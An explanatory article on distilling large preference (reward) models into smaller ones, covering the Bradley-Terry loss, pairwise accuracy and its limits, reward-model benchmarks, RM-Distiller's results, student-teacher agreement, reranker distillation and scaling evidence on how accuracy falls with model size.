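# Distilling a large preference model into a smaller one: how much accuracy is lost and when the trade is worth it

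## What a preference model is and what its accuracy measures

A preference model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score meant to track how much people would prefer that answer to others. Developers of language models use these scores to train their models and to choose between answers. Preference models are also called reward models, and *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the two terms interchangeably.

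*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that preference models range from 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to about 70 billion, and that the larger ones generally do better on material that was not in their training data. Larger models also cost more to run, so developers distil them by training a smaller preference model, the student, on the judgments of a larger one, the teacher. The student scores answers, whereas distilling preferences directly into a chat model produces a model that writes them.

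People disagree about how much accuracy the student model loses. One view is that it loses very little. Another is that the loss is real but concentrated in hard cases, so an average hides it. A third is that accuracy is a poor measure of what is lost. Judging between these views requires knowing what a preference model's scores are used for and what its accuracy measures.

### What developers use the scores for

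The best-known use of a preference model is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preference data and train a reward model (the preference model) on it, then optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the preference model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In Wang and colleagues' version, the language model writes a group of answers to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and penalises the language model for moving too far from a reference copy.

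For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the preference model with a program that checks the final answer or runs unit tests. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that simple rules often fail to capture complex human preferences, and a preference model is still useful in those cases.

A second use, best-of-N selection, leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, the preference model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

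Developers also use preference models to filter training data. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a language model writes several answers, the preference model picks the best one or few, and the developer finetunes the language model on those. *Helios* (2025), a language model for the energy industry, was trained this way on the few top-scoring answers. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI instead filtered preference data, starting with tens of millions of answer pairs whose labels were of doubtful quality. They kept a pair without further checks if their best preference model agreed with the label, and otherwise sent it to a set of language models for a new judgment.

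A preference model has to score many answers. Choosing the best of 32 answers takes 32 scorings for a single prompt, and reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the language model tries. A smaller model uses less compute for each scoring. The Skywork team accepted that base models of around 70 billion parameters give better preference models, but still built no model above 8 billion, citing "training cost and deployment practicality".

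### The Bradley-Terry model

Most preference models begin as an ordinary pretrained language model, the base model. The developer replaces its final layer, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), with one that outputs a single number. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe uses only the output at the last token of the answer, in both training and scoring. One pass through the network therefore gives the score, whereas an LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare or grade answers in text, has to generate a written verdict.

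The training data consist of pairs. Each pair holds a prompt, an answer that a human annotator or a language model chose, and an answer that the same annotator rejected. Nobody supplies the scores themselves, so the developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score A − score B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

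The margin is one answer's score minus the score of another answer to the same prompt. The sigmoid function turns the margin into the probability that the first answer is preferred. A margin of 0 gives 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, a margin of 2 gives 88% and a margin of 4 gives 98%. Because the probability depends only on the margin, adding 10 to every score would not change any probability. A score of 4.5 therefore has no meaning on its own, and raw scores from different models cannot be meaningfully compared.

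Training lowers the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

Suppose the model gives the chosen answer 1.5 and the rejected answer 0.5. The margin is 1, the model's probability for the correct outcome is 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31 (with natural logarithms). If the model reverses the scores, the margin is −1, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. The correction made in training is proportional to one minus the probability, which is 0.73 for the reversed pair, 0.27 for the correctly ordered pair and only 0.02 for a pair with a margin of 4. The largest corrections therefore come from pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

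### Pairwise accuracy and the margin

To test a preference model, a developer takes labelled pairs that played no part in training (held-out data) and counts how often the model scores the labelled winner higher. The resulting share is the pairwise accuracy:

accuracy = (pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The highest achievable accuracy is harder to determine, because people disagree about many pairs and no model can match labels that contradict each other.

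Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, not on the size of the gap. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three short answers about Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and an 8-billion-parameter preference model scored it 4.48. The second replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it wrong, and scored 4.47. The third repeats the error at greater length and scored 4.66. The correct answer beats the second by 0.01, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry probability of 50.2%, but this counts as a full win, just as a margin of 5 would.

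Two models can therefore have the same accuracy but differ a good deal in other ways. The margins below are invented, and a positive margin means the model ranked the pair correctly.

| Pair | Teacher's margin | Student's margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| 2 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| 3 | +0.5 | +0.05 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −4.0 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Average loss | 0.35 | 1.48 |

In this example, the student picks the same response as the teacher in all four pairs. But its confidence is low on the three pairs it gets right and high on the one it gets wrong, so its average loss is about four times the teacher's. Wang and colleagues report the loss on held-out pairs in their scaling experiments, and this measure reflects such differences, but most published comparisons report accuracy.

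Whether the omission matters depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-N selection uses only which answer scored highest, and the Skywork filter uses only which answer of a pair scored higher. Reinforcement learning uses the spacing between scores. If the three answers about Schrödinger's cat were one group in Wang and colleagues' scheme, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation would turn 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66 into roughly −0.65, −0.76 and +1.41. Training would then move the language model strongly towards the long wrong answer and slightly away from the correct one.

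### The test sets

Most of the accuracy figures for preference models of different sizes come from six public test sets, which use different criteria to decide which answer is better. In some sets, the better answer is the one a human voted for. In others, it is the one GPT-4 rated higher, or a correct answer paired with an incorrect one. A point of accuracy on one set is therefore not equivalent to a point on another.

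Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench, the oldest of these benchmarks, in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. It has 2,985 pairs of responses in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard (trick questions and answers that look good but miss the instruction), Safety, and Reasoning (mathematics and code). Random guessing scores 50%. The best open models had passed 95% by 2025, so the benchmark now leaves little room to tell strong models apart.

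*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the topic of the question) and ties. In the first five, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the model must score the correct answer highest, so chance is 25%. The 102 prompts in Ties each have several correct answers, as with "Name a color of the rainbow". The model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and it earns further credit if the margin between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Ties is the only part of these benchmarks that scores margins directly, and it counts for a sixth of the final score, which is an unweighted average over the domains. Some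 researchers leave it out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, uses only the other 1,763 prompts, with 500 for development and 1,263 for testing LLM judges.

The best-of-four format also widens accuracy gaps between models. If the three comparisons for a prompt were independent, a model that wins each one 90% of the time would pass 73% of prompts, and a model that wins each one 88% of the time would pass 68%. The two-point gap would grow to nearly five. The effect is smaller in practice because the comparisons share the same correct answer and so are not independent, but a gap on RewardBench 2 still should not be read as a gap in pairwise accuracy.

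RM-Bench tests whether style misleads a preference model. Liu and colleagues prepared a right and a wrong answer to each of 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code, with each answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. On Easy comparisons the right answer has the richer style, on Normal ones the styles match, and on Hard ones the wrong answer has the richer style. Random guessing would score 50% at every level, but a model that favors long, well-formatted answers regardless of correctness will score lower than that on Hard comparisons. One of the leading models of 2024 scored 46.6% on them.

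PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) has two parts, which papers usually report separately. For the first, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, drew 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Accuracy on this part excludes votes for a tie. The second part covers correctness, with 2,555 prompts from five existing benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 answers, all from one language model and all checked automatically. Pairwise accuracy on this part is measured on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Chance accuracy is 50% on both parts.

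*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers 49 kinds of real user request, 37 testing helpfulness and 12 testing harmlessness. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the answers and used the ratings to build 10,067 helpfulness pairs and 7,064 harmlessness pairs, on which guessing is right half the time. They also built 3,786 best-of-N lists, in which a model must score one winner above two or more losers, so guessing succeeds at most a third of the time. Because the labels come from GPT-4, a high score on RMB mainly shows agreement with GPT-4, whose choices matched those of human annotators about three times in four on a sample of 200 pairs.

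JudgeBench is by far the smallest, with 350 pairs, of which 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding. A single coding pair therefore moves the coding score by 2.4 points. To build the dataset, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024, *JudgeBench*) had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one, which keeps the style of the two answers close. A preference model that guesses at random would score about 50%. LLM judges see each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and get no credit if their verdict changes with the order. They can score well under 50% as a result, so their JudgeBench scores are not directly comparable with those of preference models.

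## How a smaller preference model is trained from a larger one

A developer trains the smaller model like any other preference model, except that the labels come from a larger model instead of from people. The result depends on the larger model, the small model the developer starts from, the answer pairs, and how much of the larger model's judgment of each pair the training loss uses.

### The recipe

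*RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest comparison of ways to train a smaller preference model from a larger one. The developer first picks a small base model, which in this paper is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion parameters. The developer then replaces its final layer with one that outputs a single number, as in any preference model.

The next step is to collect answer pairs. Zhou and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from a public preference dataset released by Skywork AI. In their main experiment, they kept only the instructions, had four open chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer each one, and picked two of the four answers at random.

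The teacher judges each pair of answers. Zhou and colleagues used two teachers in separate runs, OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-14B. They prompted each teacher to rate each answer from 1 to 10 with no explanation, and the higher-rated answer became the chosen one. Both teachers are LLM judges, but a teacher can also be a large preference model, as in the gold-model experiments on overoptimisation, or a language model that rates single outputs. In *Thinking with DistilQwen* (2025), very large models rate chains of reasoning on two scales, and a separate 7-billion-parameter student learns to predict the ratings on each scale.

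Training takes relatively little compute. Zhou and colleagues made one pass over the data in about three GPU-hours. The last step is to test the student on held-out data. If the teacher also labelled the test pairs, the test measures agreement with the teacher, and copying the teacher's mistakes raises the student's score.

### What comes from the base model and what comes from the teacher

The teacher provides only its judgments on the training pairs. The student's knowledge of language, facts and code comes from its base model, which also determines much of how the student behaves on answers unlike any in the training data.

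In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied how much preference models retain from their base models. They had ten leading preference models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For models built on Google's Gemma, on average, five of the ten top-scoring words concerned relationships, such as "Love" and "Harmony", and none concerned individual achievement or freedom. Models built on Meta's Llama favored words like "Freedom" and "Opportunity" more. Even when two models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, one favored "Love" and the other "Freedom". An earlier analysis of the ten models attributed over a quarter of the variance in their word rankings to the choice of base model. Christian and colleagues then trained their own preference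 models on different bases with identical data and settings, and the difference appeared again.

A student built on a different model family from its teacher will probably disagree with it on matters the training pairs didn't cover. The student's test score depends on its base model and the training pairs as well as the teacher, so a gap between the student's score and the teacher's does not by itself measure how much accuracy distillation loses.

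The control that isolates distillation is the same small base model trained on the original human labels for the same pairs. With it, the gap splits into two parts:

teacher − student = (teacher − control) + (control − student)

The first bracket is the accuracy lost by using a small model, and the second is the accuracy lost by taking labels from the teacher instead of from people. Suppose the teacher scores 90%, the control 86% and the student 87%. The student is three points behind the teacher, but distillation has gained a point, because the control, which is the same size as the student, is four points behind.

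Zhou and colleagues ran something close to this control. They trained the 3B base on the Skywork dataset's own answer pairs and labels, with no teacher, and it scored 73.8% on RewardBench. The same base trained on GPT-4o's hard labels scored 70.3%. But the second model also trained on different answers, written by the four chat models, so the 3.5-point difference cannot be attributed to the labels alone. The model without a teacher scored much higher on Chat Hard (71.3% against 37.7%) and much lower on Reasoning (60.0% against 81.0%), which suggests that the models learned different things from the two sets of pairs.

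### Hard labels, soft labels and margins

A teacher that produces scores gives more information than the name of the winner, and the training loss determines how much of it the student receives. Let *d* be the student's margin on a pair, *t* the teacher's margin on the same pair, and *p* = sigmoid(*t*) the teacher's probability that the first answer is better. There are three common losses:

hard label: loss = −log sigmoid(*d*)

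soft label: loss = −*p* log sigmoid(*d*) − (1 − *p*) log(1 − sigmoid(*d*))

regression on the margin: loss = (*d* − *t*)²

The hard-label loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, with the teacher in the annotator's place.

Suppose the teacher scores two answers 1.5 and 1.0. The margin of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% chance that the first answer is better. Halfway through training, the student's margin on this pair is 2, which corresponds to 88%. The student ranks the answers in the same order as the teacher but is much more confident.

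The hard label records only that the first answer won. The loss is 0.13 and would fall further with a larger margin, so training raises the student's margin, moving it away from the teacher's margin of 0.5. With the soft label, the loss is 0.88 and reaches its minimum of 0.66 when the student's margin is 0.5, so training lowers the margin. The minimum is above zero because the teacher gives both answers some probability. Regression also lowers the margin, and its loss falls from 2.25 towards zero as the margin approaches 0.5.

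A second pair on which the student's margin is also 2, but the teacher's is 4, shows what the hard label discards:

| Signal | Teacher's margin 0.5 | Teacher's margin 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | loss 0.13, margin goes up | loss 0.13, margin goes up |
| Soft label | loss 0.88, margin goes down | loss 0.16, margin goes up |
| Regression on the margin | loss 2.25, margin goes down | loss 4.00, margin goes up |

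If the teacher always gives the same verdict on a pair, its hard labels don't show how strong the preference is, so a near tie and a clear win produce the same correction. Human hard labels lose less of this information when several people judge each pair. For example, if 62 of 100 annotators prefer the first answer, minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss over their votes gives a margin of about 0.5.

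Soft labels and regression differ mainly on pairs with a clear winner. Teacher margins of 4 and 8 become soft labels of 98.2% and 99.97%, which are nearly the same target, whereas regression trains the student to produce a margin twice as large for the second pair. Regression therefore uses more of the student's capacity to copy the size of large gaps. Both methods also use the teacher's scale without correcting it. When an LLM judge rates answers from 1 to 10, the sigmoid turns a one-point difference into a probability of 73%, although nothing in the rating prompt says that one point should mean that probability.

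Soft labels predate preference models for language. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the term "distillation" for training a small classifier on a large one's output probabilities, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. Hinton and colleagues argued that the probabilities of wrong answers also carry information. For example, a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. Because these probabilities are often close to zero, they spread them out by dividing the network's raw outputs by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities. They also found it helpful to add a second loss on the true labels, usually with a considerably lower weight.

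"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test of distillation on handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 errors when it was also trained to match the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20, so distillation closed about nine tenths of the gap. In another run, the small network, or student, was trained without any examples of the digit 3. After one bias term was corrected, it still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

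Hinton and colleagues also proved that matching the raw outputs directly is the high-temperature limit of soft labels. For a preference pair, the correction to the student's margin at temperature T is

(1/T) × [sigmoid(*d*/T) − sigmoid(*t*/T)] ≈ (*d* − *t*) / 4T² when T is large

and this is proportional to the correction from the squared loss (*d* − *t*)². Regression on the margin and soft labels are therefore two ends of one family of methods.

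Soft labels may help less here than they did for Hinton and colleagues. The soft label for a preference pair holds only one independent number because there are two possible outcomes, whereas the soft label for a digit holds nine because there are ten possible classes. *Z-Reward* (2026), which trains preference models for generated images, keeps more of the teacher's output. Its teacher reasons in text before scoring an image, and its student learns the teacher's whole distribution over possible scores, without the reasoning.

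Zhou and colleagues compared the three losses on the same student and the same pairs. With GPT-4o as the teacher, RewardBench accuracy was 70.3% for hard labels, 71.6% for soft labels and 72.7% for regression on the margin. With Qwen3-14B, it was 71.8%, 72.5% and 75.7%. The order was the same with both teachers, although a difference of about one point on 2,985 pairs could be chance. A student that predicted the teacher's ratings of individual answers instead of using pairs did about as well as margin regression, scoring 74.5% with GPT-4o and 74.0% with Qwen3-14B. Accuracy varied by roughly one to four points depending on the loss.

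### RM-Distiller

Plain hard-label distillation can lose much more than a few points of accuracy when the wrong answer has the richer style, as in RM-Bench's Hard comparisons. GPT-4o gets 48.2% of these right when prompted as a judge, while the 3B student trained on its hard labels gets 13.6%. On Easy comparisons, in which the right answer has the richer style, the student scores higher than its teacher, at 91.9% against 83.8%.

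The student evidently learned to prefer longer and more elaborate answers. When two different chat models answer an instruction, the better answer often differs from the worse one in length, formatting and tone as well as in correctness, so a small model can predict many of the teacher's labels from style alone. The student then has a much stronger style bias than the teacher. The untrained 3B base, prompted as a judge, got 34.3% of the Hard comparisons right, so distillation seems to have made the model worse on these pairs.

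Zhou and colleagues added three things to the basic recipe, one after another. The first was regression on the teacher's margin.

The second was a set of rewritten pairs. The teacher compares the rejected answer with an answer of its own, explains what is wrong with the rejected one, and then corrects it with as few changes as possible. In one example, the question is how to get the last element of a Python list. The rejected answer recommends `L[0]`, and the rewritten answer changes only that, to `L[-1]`. Since the two answers have the same length and style, style cannot predict the winner. The teacher then rates the corrected answer with the rejected answer's old rating in view. Without this anchor, a teacher often gives two nearly identical answers the same rating. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, anchored ratings gave a RewardBench accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 75.8% for unanchored ones.

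The third addition was a language-modelling loss. The student keeps its original output layer during training and is trained to predict the teacher's written answers alongside its scoring task. This is meant to preserve what it learned as a language model.

| 3B student | RewardBench (GPT-4o) | RewardBench (Qwen3-14B) | RM-Bench Hard (GPT-4o) | RM-Bench Hard (Qwen3-14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 70.3 | 71.8 | 13.6 | 19.8 |
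| + regression on the margin | 72.7 | 75.7 | 19.0 | 25.3 |
| + rewritten pairs | 76.8 | 78.7 | 34.6 | 30.3 |
| + language-modelling loss | 79.5 | 80.2 | 32.2 | 34.6 |
| The teacher itself | 82.4 | 83.9 | 48.2 | 52.1 |

With GPT-4o as the teacher, the three additions raised the student's RewardBench accuracy by 9.2 points and cut the gap between student and teacher from 12.1 points to 2.9. The student's size, the teacher and the instructions stayed the same, so a large part of the original gap came from the crude training method, not the student's size. The rewritten pairs brought the largest single gain with GPT-4o, 4.1 points, but Zhou and colleagues added them to the original pairs instead of replacing those pairs, so some of the gain may come from having more training data.

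In the Hard column, even the full recipe leaves the student 16 to 18 points behind its teacher. The student's accuracy is well below the 50% expected from random guessing and about the same as the untrained base model's. The model trained on the Skywork dataset's own pairs without a teacher scored 43.2%, which again suggests that the choice of answer pairs is the main cause.

The recipe matters most when data are scarce. With only 1,000 instructions and GPT-4o as the teacher, the student trained on hard labels scored 50.3% on RewardBench, no better than guessing, while the student trained with the full recipe scored 76.1%. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, the scores were 64.6% and 76.4%. On Arabic preference data, with Qwen3-14B as the teacher and 10,000 instructions, the student scored 85.4% with the full recipe and 72.2% with hard labels. Several general-purpose preference models with 8 billion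 parameters, trained on far more data, scored between 75.9% and 83.2% on the same Arabic test.

Zhou and colleagues then used the distilled models to train chat models by reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama reached a length-adjusted win rate of 17.9% when trained with rewards from the hard-label student and 20.1% with rewards from the full-recipe student. The algorithm and prompts were the same in both cases. In a customer-service application, five expert annotators rated answers from 1 to 5. The average was 3.1 before reinforcement learning, 3.4 with the hard-label student and 3.5 with the full recipe. Zhou and colleagues call this a large margin, but a tenth of a point on a five-point scale is a small gain from a preference model that is nine points more accurate on RewardBench.

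### Agreement with the teacher and accuracy

Some student models score higher than their teachers. Zhou and colleagues ran a second version of their experiment on the Skywork dataset's own answer pairs. With GPT-4o as the teacher, the student trained with the full recipe scored 83.6% on RewardBench, while GPT-4o scored 82.4%. On IFBench, which tests whether a model can pick out answers that meet detailed instructions, a student scored 57.9% and GPT-4o scored 50.8%.

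In the second version of the experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the teacher's choice matched the dataset's label. This filtering removed many of the teacher's errors before the student was trained, and it gave the student information from the original labels that the teacher lacked.

A student can also be more accurate than the unfiltered labels it is trained on if the teacher's errors have no pattern. If a teacher mislabels a random 20% of pairs, a small model cannot predict which ones, so it learns the patterns in the other 80% and can end up more than 80% accurate. If the teacher makes systematic errors, such as favouring long answers, the student can learn them as easily as correct patterns. The form of the output may also matter. An LLM judge that rates answers in whole numbers produces ties, and its verdict can depend on the order in which it reads the answers,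 while a preference model scores each answer separately on a continuous scale.

In each of these cases the student is more accurate because it disagrees with its teacher on some pairs. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) noted that, for classifiers in general, a student that matched its teacher perfectly could not outperform it. They separated fidelity, how closely the student matches the teacher, from generalisation, how well it does on new data.

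For preference pairs the relation between the two is simple arithmetic. Each pair has two possible verdicts, so whenever student and teacher disagree, exactly one of them matches the label. The difference in accuracy is therefore

teacher's accuracy − student's accuracy = (share of pairs where only the teacher is right) − (share of pairs where only the student is right)

Suppose the teacher gets 800 of 1,000 pairs right. The student disagrees with it on 150 pairs, and the label matches the teacher on 80 of those and the student on 70. The student then gets 790 right, so its accuracy is only one point below the teacher's, at 79%, even though it differs from the teacher on 15% of pairs. Accuracy alone only loosely limits agreement, since two models that are both 80% accurate could agree on anywhere from 60% to 100% of pairs.

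Stanton and colleagues found low agreement between student and teacher even under favourable conditions. Using a standard set of images in 100 classes, they distilled a network into a student with the same architecture, so the student was large enough to match its teacher. Adding synthetic images to the training data made the student agree with the teacher more often but also made it less accurate. When the teacher was a more accurate ensemble of three networks, adding synthetic images increased both agreement and accuracy. With an ensemble of five networks as the teacher, the best of many training variants reached 86% agreement on test images.

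High agreement between a student and its teacher can also mislead, because two accurate models often agree even if neither learned from the other. To check for this, Stanton and colleagues trained additional students on an unrelated teacher and found that, in many cases, these students agreed with the original teacher almost as often as its own students did. The same check would be useful for preference models, since a student that agrees with its teacher on 85% of pairs may have learned little that is specific to that teacher.

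Agreement was low mainly because of optimisation, as students failed to match the teacher even on the data they trained on. In one experiment, increasing training from 300 to 5,000 passes over the data raised agreement on that data only from 79% to 83%. Students reached near-perfect agreement only when they started from weights already close to the teacher's. These were mostly small image networks trained from scratch, so the percentages do not transfer to preference models, which start from a pretrained language model. But a later study of language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025), also found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance.

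A student's agreement with its teacher still matters to a developer who wants more than accuracy. When the teacher was an ensemble, the students that matched it best were always the best calibrated, meaning that their predicted probabilities came closest to the actual frequencies, though they were not always the most accurate. Someone who has already checked a large preference model for safety or bias also needs the small one to agree with it, and equal accuracy does not guarantee that.

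### Lessons from document rankers

Search engine developers often face nearly the same problem when they distil large rerankers into small ones. A reranker scores each document in a list for a given query, then sorts the list by score. The usual statistical model, Plackett-Luce, extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to lists. It picks the top document with a probability that depends on the scores, then the next from those that remain, and so on. Research on rerankers in 2026 concentrated on whether the student should learn from a fixed set of teacher judgments or from feedback on its own rankings.

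Prabhakar, Pan and Ankisettipalli (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO*, distilled a 4-billion-parameter reranker into one of about 1 billion. In one version, the student learned to match the teacher's distribution of scores. In the other, a program randomly sampled eight rankings of each list of documents using the student's current scores, and graded each ranking by how near the top it placed the documents that the teacher scored highly. Training then made the better rankings more likely.

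The two methods nearly tied on queries like those in training, scoring 76.2 and 76.1 on a 100-point measure of ranking quality. On eleven retrieval tasks from outside the training data, feedback on the student's own rankings scored 76.7, compared with 72.1 for the other method. The true advantage is probably smaller than this 4.6-point gap, because a query-by-query comparison of the same two models gives an average difference of 2.2 points, and the lead on a broader set of 126 tasks was 2.4. Most of the variants also come from a single training run.

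The study includes a control student trained directly on relevance labels, without a teacher. On the eleven outside tasks, it scored 72.4 and the student trained by fixed distillation scored 72.1, so learning from the teacher's fixed judgments was no better than learning from ordinary labels once the queries changed. Training on hard labels gave the best result of the main variants on familiar queries, but that student scored 73.7 on the outside tasks, three points below the student trained on the teacher's graded scores.

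The student also averaged higher than its teacher on the outside tasks, 76.7 to 68.8, although the teacher scored higher on six of the eleven. The gap in the averages comes mainly from one task, finding scientific papers, where the teacher scored 12.5 and the student 99.5. Prabhakar and colleagues describe the student as repairing the teacher's failures. But the student's base model had scored 98.2 on that task before distillation, so here the student mostly kept an ability it already had.

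It is not obvious why a student's own rankings should help. In this experiment the teacher gives each document one fixed score, so grading a new ordering of the same documents adds no information from the teacher and only changes which of the student's mistakes the training penalises most. *SPD* (2026) argues that a reranker which scores a whole list in one pass has no sequence of steps for a teacher to correct, and that one round of teacher judgments is enough. Its data also show that those judgments can be incomplete. On public benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter teacher named only 21 to 27 of the 50 items it was asked to rank, and the remaining items in each training label stayed in their input order.

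*DecisionRank* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher whose feedback depends on the student's ranking. The teacher takes the documents the student has placed at the top so far as input and gives probabilities for which should come next. With a 27-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student, this method scored 0.5 to 0.9 points higher than fixed distillation on four benchmarks, and repeated runs on two of them confirmed the gain. But the gain was no larger on the two benchmarks furthest from the training data (0.5 and 0.6 points) than on the two closest to it (0.8 and 0.9), so the advantage that Prabhakar and colleagues found under changed conditions may be specific to their set-up, in which one teacher failed badly.

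In Wu and colleagues' tests on ordinary web search, students of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all beat the 27-billion-parameter teacher, the smallest by 0.9 points. But on medical questions that require reasoning to find the right document, all three trailed the teacher, the 8-billion-parameter student by 3.1 points and the 1.7-billion-parameter student by 8.2 points.

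## The view that a small preference model loses little accuracy

Some developers think the quality of the training data matters more than the size of the preference model, and that average accuracy falls only slowly as the model shrinks. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI make the strongest case for this view. Their preference model with 1.7 billion parameters scores higher on average than the best earlier model with 70 billion, a result they describe as "effectively bridging the model size gap". Developers who hold this view would pay for better labels before paying for a larger model.

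### Two early measurements

The first measurements of how accuracy depends on size come from text summarisation. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained seven preference models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Accuracy on held-out data rose by about 1.8 points with each doubling of model size and about 1.1 points with each doubling of data. Size had a similar effect on summaries of news articles, which the models had not seen in training. A 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed with human labels 62.4% of the time and a 6.7-billion-parameter model 66.5%, a gain of about 1.7 points per doubling. Human labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time, so the larger model agreed with a labeller about as often as another labeller did.

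Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a much weaker effect of size. Their models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and learned from comparisons in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two chat replies. Accuracy roughly followed this formula, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons:

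accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

If the logarithms are natural ones, doubling the model adds about half a point and doubling the data adds about one point.

A developer who halves the model can make up for the lost accuracy with more data. The amount needed is

data multiplier = 2^(points lost by halving the model / points gained by doubling the data)

Stiennon and colleagues' figures imply that a model half the size needs 2^(1.8/1.1), or about 3.1, times as much data to match the original's accuracy. Bai and colleagues' figures imply 2^(0.007/0.015), or about 1.4, times as much, regardless of the base of the logarithms. For a model one eighth of the original size, the multipliers rise to about 30 and 2.6.

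Both groups found that doubling the data adds about one point, but they disagree about the effect of model size. Their different datasets probably explain much of the disagreement. When Bai and colleagues trained their own models on Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, accuracy no longer rose smoothly with model size. It jumped somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, perhaps because a model with 6 billion parameters had written the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues' models lie on both sides of that jump, so their 1.8 points per doubling of model size may be an average of one large jump and smaller gains elsewhere.

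The training also differed, because Bai and colleagues trained every model on comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before using any human feedback. This may have helped the small models catch up.

Noisy labels are a less convincing explanation. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time in the summarisation project but only about 63% in Bai and colleagues' project. However, random errors in test labels shrink the measured effects of model size and data by the same factor, so they don't change the ratio between the two, which determines how much extra data a smaller model needs.

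All of these models learned from human labels, so the two fits leave out any further loss from distillation.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

The main modern evidence for this view is Skywork-Reward-V2 (Liu et al., 2025), a series of preference models with at most 8 billion parameters. All the models in the main series were trained on the same 26 million preference pairs with the standard Bradley-Terry loss, so differences between them come from the base model and its size.

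Liu and colleagues selected these pairs from a pool of 40 million, which they had gathered from more than 40 public sources. In the first stage, human annotators checked pairs under a written protocol that, for example, required them to look up factual claims with a search engine. Liu and colleagues then trained a preference model, found the human-checked pairs it got wrong, and pulled similar pairs from the unchecked pool. A group of LLM judges labelled the new pairs, with up to eight similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

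The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help. A pair passed the strictest filter if its original label agreed with a preference model trained only on human-checked pairs and also with either the LLM judges or the best preference model from the first stage. The judges included models far larger than 8 billion parameters, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so the Skywork models were partly distilled from larger ones.

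Liu and colleagues measured the effect of this curation on an earlier version of the dataset, which had 16 million pairs. Adding uncurated data raised the average test score from 70.0 to 72.2. Filtering the data with LLM judges and a preference model, but no human guidance, raised the score from 71.0 to 74.2. With human guidance, it rose from 71.0 to 79.0, more than twice the gain without it.

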